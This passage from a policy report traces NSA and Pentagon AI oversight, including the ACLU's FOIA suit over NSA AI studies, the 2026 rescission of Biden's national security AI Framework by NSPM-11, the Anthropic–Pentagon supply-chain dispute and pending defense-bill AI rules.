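A newer audit suggests that the NSA's controls on AI still needed work. Congress had required the NSA's inspector general to assess the agency's progress in adopting AI, its compliance with AI policies and any barriers to faster adoption. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers October 2024 to March 2025, describes the agency's system for governing AI as "still evolving" and finds that the agency could strengthen its oversight. The NSA agreed with the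 recommendations. The reporting period ended three weeks before the Framework's April 2025 deadline for the minimum practices, but the public summary does not cover whether the NSA was ready to meet it.

It is unclear whether the NSA and the Pentagon have carried out the 2022 recommendations. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War (DoW), began checking on unfinished AI recommendations from five earlier reports. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) does not list the 2022 evaluation among them. The agencies may have completed the work, or the office may have left the evaluation out for another reason.

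The list did include a classified August 2023 evaluation of how Defense Department intelligence agencies use human language technology, such as software for transcribing and translating speech. The NSA is one of those agencies. The ACLU did not name this evaluation in its request, but it asked for reports created since the start of 2023, which would include the evaluation if it discusses the NSA's use of AI.

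### The status of the case

The lawsuit's own results are much less clear. In May 2025, the ACLU's (2024) page about the case listed the suit as ongoing and mentioned no released records. But the ACLU had last updated the page on 13 May 2024, less than three weeks after suing, so it doesn't show whether the government produced anything in the following year.

The best later evidence is a June 2025 article from the legal news service Mealey's, *Parties* (2025), about two lawsuits over AI use by the Defense Department and the NSA. In joint status reports filed in separate courts, the parties said that they were actively negotiating over the requests or that production of records had already begun. The article's public summary names neither suit, but *ACLU v. NSA* fits the description well, and the other could plausibly be the journalist's suit in Washington. Even if one of them was the ACLU's,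 the summary doesn't make clear whether the NSA was handing over records or still discussing which ones to search for.

Negotiation is normal in these cases. The two sides often agree on a narrower search and a schedule of releases, and ask the judge to rule only on the withholdings they still dispute. The ACLU settled an earlier suit, also called *ACLU v. NSA*, which it had filed in 2023 to obtain opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. After talks and further searches, the government agreed to pay $9,500 in legal fees and costs, and the court dismissed the case in April 2024, according to Haska and Molina (2023).

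The ACLU has also won important records through longer litigation. In 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release a redacted legal memo on the targeted killing of American citizens, in a case brought by the ACLU and *The New York Times*. The court relied partly on officials' public statements about the legal reasoning. That ruling could help the ACLU somewhat against the NSA, but Nakasone's remarks confirmed that the AI studies existed while revealing little of what was in them.

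The known lawsuit mainly seeks records from before the memorandum. The ACLU made its request seven months before Biden signed the memorandum, so the request does not mention the Framework's inventories of high-impact AI, its waivers or any policies that agencies wrote to comply with it.

A few of those later records might still fall within the request. The ACLU set a start date but no end date for its second and third categories, and agencies ordinarily look for records they have on the day a search begins. A search begun in spring 2024 would have missed everything written under the memorandum, though an early inventory might have been included if the search began a year later. Anyone who wanted the NSA's waivers would do better to file a new request. The agency would still have to process it, because the memorandum's rescission did not exempt existing records from FOIA.

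## What became of the safeguards after Biden left office?

The memorandum and the Framework formally stayed in force for the first 16 months of President Trump's second term. Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. There is little public evidence of how closely agencies followed the rescinded rules or whether officials finished the new policy.

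### The memorandum's last 16 months

In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to the memorandum, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The revocation does not seem to have ended the memorandum, which Biden had issued as a separate directive. Trump rescinded the memorandum by name in 2026, which he probably would not have needed to do if it had already lapsed.

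On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review measures taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The deadline for the Framework's minimum practices was still three months away, and an agency could reasonably have guessed that the rules would not last.

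In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10, its policy for other federal AI, with M-25-21. The Framework had taken much of its list of high-impact uses from M-24-10's appendix, so part of the list was now based on a document that OMB had withdrawn.

The Framework required agencies to publish the categories they had added to its lists, their waiver totals and their oversight officials' yearly reports. It is unclear whether they ever did, though they may have done so without attracting attention.

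More is known about the Pentagon's use of AI in general. Its officials had counted 378 uses by February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The figure does not show how many of those uses were high impact or had waivers. In a separate review of generative AI, GAO left the Pentagon out of its comparison of agencies' AI inventories because the department is exempt from some public reporting requirements.

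The October report covered the Pentagon's own "Responsible AI" guidance, which dates back to ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended that the office define people's roles in the forum where officials settle Responsible AI issues, and decide how often the forum should meet. Since August 2025, the head of the office has reported to an under secretary instead of the higher-ranking deputy secretary. The same office would presumably have done much of the Pentagon's work under the Framework, so it may have struggled with that too.

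### What NSPM-11 ordered

Most of NSPM-11 is about expanding the use of AI and keeping it secure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that NSPM-11 calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models and data centers against foreign adversaries. Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", buy from several vendors and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".

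NSPM-11 covers civil liberties in one paragraph. It bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and the laws that protect Americans' privacy. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for meeting these obligations. The memorandum does not mention the Chief AI Officers, governance boards or civil liberties officials who were responsible for this work under the Framework.

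These bans are broad, but it is hard to tell what they add. A ban on unlawful surveillance forbids what the law already forbids, a weakness shared by several of the Framework's bans. The word "unauthorized" may go a little further, since an agency's own policy can prohibit something legal. The ban on censorship is arguably stronger than its predecessor, because the Framework barred agencies only from "unlawfully" suppressing speech. But NSPM-11 doesn't define censorship or ideological bias, although it defines "robustness" and "steerability".

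The two sets of rules differ most in their detail:

| | The Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific bans, several of them limited by words such as "unlawfully" and "solely" | Three general bans, on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Risk assessment, realistic tests and bias checks for high-impact AI | Tests of security and performance for all AI, with methods to follow |
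| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard for up to a year | Let an agency keep a contractor that has repeatedly violated the policy, for up to a year |
| Who hears of a waiver | Agency leaders at once; the department head and national security adviser within three days | Two White House aides, within 30 days |
| Public reporting | Waiver totals, added categories and parts of the oversight reports | None required |

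NSPM-11's testing requirement is broader than the Framework's, which covered only high-impact AI and some decisions about federal staff. But its tests have a narrower purpose. Agencies must make sure that systems are reliable, secure, available and able to work together, but NSPM-11 does not require them to check whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. A threat score for travellers could pass a test of overall reliability and still wrongly flag one ethnic group far more often than the rest.

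NSPM-11 has no counterpart to several of the Framework's specific limits, including the bans on most emotion detection and on inferring people's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, and the rule that kept a human involved in decisions on nuclear weapons. Other laws and policies may still restrict some of these uses. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons remained in effect, but Trump ordered the department to update it by 3 September 2026 and review it every year.

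### The missing replacement policy

NSPM-11 rescinded the old rules immediately. Trump told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems, to write detailed new ones by 3 September 2026. He also ordered a classified annex by the same date. That June he re-established the committee and designated the NSA's director as national manager for national security systems, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

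In early December, three months after the deadline, there still seemed to be no public report that the policy had been issued. OMB and the committee may have missed the deadline, or they may have issued the policy without announcing it. Biden's memorandum required a public Framework, whereas NSPM-11 requires the new policy to cover "implementation and reporting" but does not say that the policy or the reports must be public.

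In the meantime, a department with its own AI rules could have kept using them, because the White House had told agencies in NSPM-11 to revise their policies after the new guidance came out. But the department no longer had to follow the Framework's minimum practices, and it could change its own rules without consulting anyone outside.

One good reason to expect a substantial new policy is that NSPM-11 called for it to match the rules for other federal AI, such as OMB's M-25-21, as closely as possible "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 requires minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must have a plan to suspend a system if it performs poorly, and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risks. A policy that copied M-25-21 would be stricter in this respect than the Framework's monitoring provisions, but it probably would not restore the nine bans, because M-25-21 works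 mainly through required practices.

The phrase "to the extent appropriate" lets OMB and the committee drop any of this. NSPM-11 also required the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods by 3 October to two White House officials for review. The NSA would therefore have a large part in designing the tests for its own AI, which makes the ACLU's complaint about agencies policing themselves at least as relevant as it was in 2024.

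### Did the old rules get in the way?

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and for a dangerous dependence on single vendors. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called the 2024 memorandum outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

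Neither document names a system that the Framework delayed or a mandate that was ideological. The charge of ideological mandates may refer to the checks for discrimination and bias. The rules could plausibly have slowed some projects, since risk assessments, independent evaluations and yearly inventories take staff time, and GAO found that the Pentagon was short of the right staff even for its own guidance.

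The charge about vendors is weaker. The Framework did not require agencies to depend on one company. In May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum, the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from eight leading AI companies on classified networks, as the White House's own fact sheet mentions. The Framework may have delayed those agreements, or the Pentagon may have stopped paying attention to it by then, but the rules clearly didn't prevent the Pentagon from using several vendors.

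EPIC took the opposite view from the administration, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 offered "lip service" to civil liberties and gave agencies little idea of how to protect them. It contrasted this with the concrete steps in the Framework. The text supports the contrast, although EPIC did not discuss the replacement policy, which could supply some of the missing steps.

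EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens, and Biden's 2023 order had used the broader term "United States persons". A presidential memorandum can't take away anyone's constitutional rights, so the immediate legal effect is probably small. The wording could still matter if officials use it to decide whose data to handle carefully.

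*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a pair of more favourable essays by two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, saw "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. He pointed out that experts in both parties had long wanted humans to stay accountable for military AI. He mainly worried about whether anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out such a policy, because accountability only works if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power.

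Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, called NSPM-11 "neither deregulation nor acceleration". In his view, the government depends on AI it cannot build itself and is using contracts and its own testing to make sure it can rely on that AI. He listed independent evaluation as one of the tools for this, but NSPM-11 does not require it.

Horowitz is right that the principles carried over, since both presidents wanted fast adoption, tested systems and human accountability. But Trump removed the detailed requirements, which were the practical protection for someone whom an AI system wrongly labels a threat. Klare sees NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution, but he is comparing it with Trump's own earlier policies, which mostly tried to remove restrictions on AI companies.

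### The ACLU's response

The ACLU's reaction to Trump's AI policies has been mixed. When OMB issued M-25-21, the ACLU welcomed that agencies still had to test AI before use, assess its impact and stop using systems that were not safe or fair enough. M-25-21 also kept human oversight, monitoring and appeals. The ACLU's main criticism was that OMB had dropped the requirement to notify people explicitly when AI contributed to a decision against them.

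That omission makes the surviving right of appeal less useful, since people are unlikely to challenge an AI system's role in a decision if they don't know about it. Toomey had complained in 2024 that the public would get no notice under the national security memorandum, and a replacement policy modelled on M-25-21 would probably not fix this.

The ACLU was much more hostile to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which it called "a dangerous step backward" for civil rights. It objected mainly to the plan's pressure on states not to regulate AI and did not discuss intelligence or military uses. It is unclear whether the ACLU commented publicly on NSPM-11.

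The ACLU got involved in a related dispute over surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that would keep the company out of defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech.

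In March 2026, the ACLU and CDT asked the federal appeals court in Washington to accept a brief in favour of preliminary relief for the company (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). In its announcement, the ACLU warned of the dangers of forcing AI companies to let the government use their tools for mass domestic surveillance.

The two courts have since disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard arguments on 30 July (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026), and in August the court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The Washington court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith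 Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

NSPM-11 came out during this dispute and strengthened the government's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Read narrowly, the policy covers only technical control, so a company that couldn't switch the system off might still be able to limit its use by contract. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

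For the ACLU's purposes, Anthropic's terms were a rare outside limit on surveillance AI, but a fragile one, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers and did. Nguyen argued that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what surveillance is acceptable. He wanted Congress to decide.

### Bills in Congress

Toomey had asked senators to consider legislation in 2023, when the memorandum was still only a plan. A statute would be more durable than both presidents' directives because a new president could not rescind it with a signature.

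The nearest thing to this in 2026 was a section of the annual defense bill. On 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would require:

- human supervision of these systems, with a way to intervene or shut them down;
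- records of how a system selected its targets;
- realistic testing, overseen by the Pentagon's operational test office;
- a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- a complete ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Some of this would put into law what the Framework had only made policy. The nuclear provision, for example, resembles one of the nine bans. But the White House had proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds, which would make it harder for the office to do the extra work.

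The bill would do less about the uses that most concern the ACLU. It deals largely with weapons and military operations, and Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival bills from Democratic senators. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. On 22 October, Allison McManus was still pressing lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.
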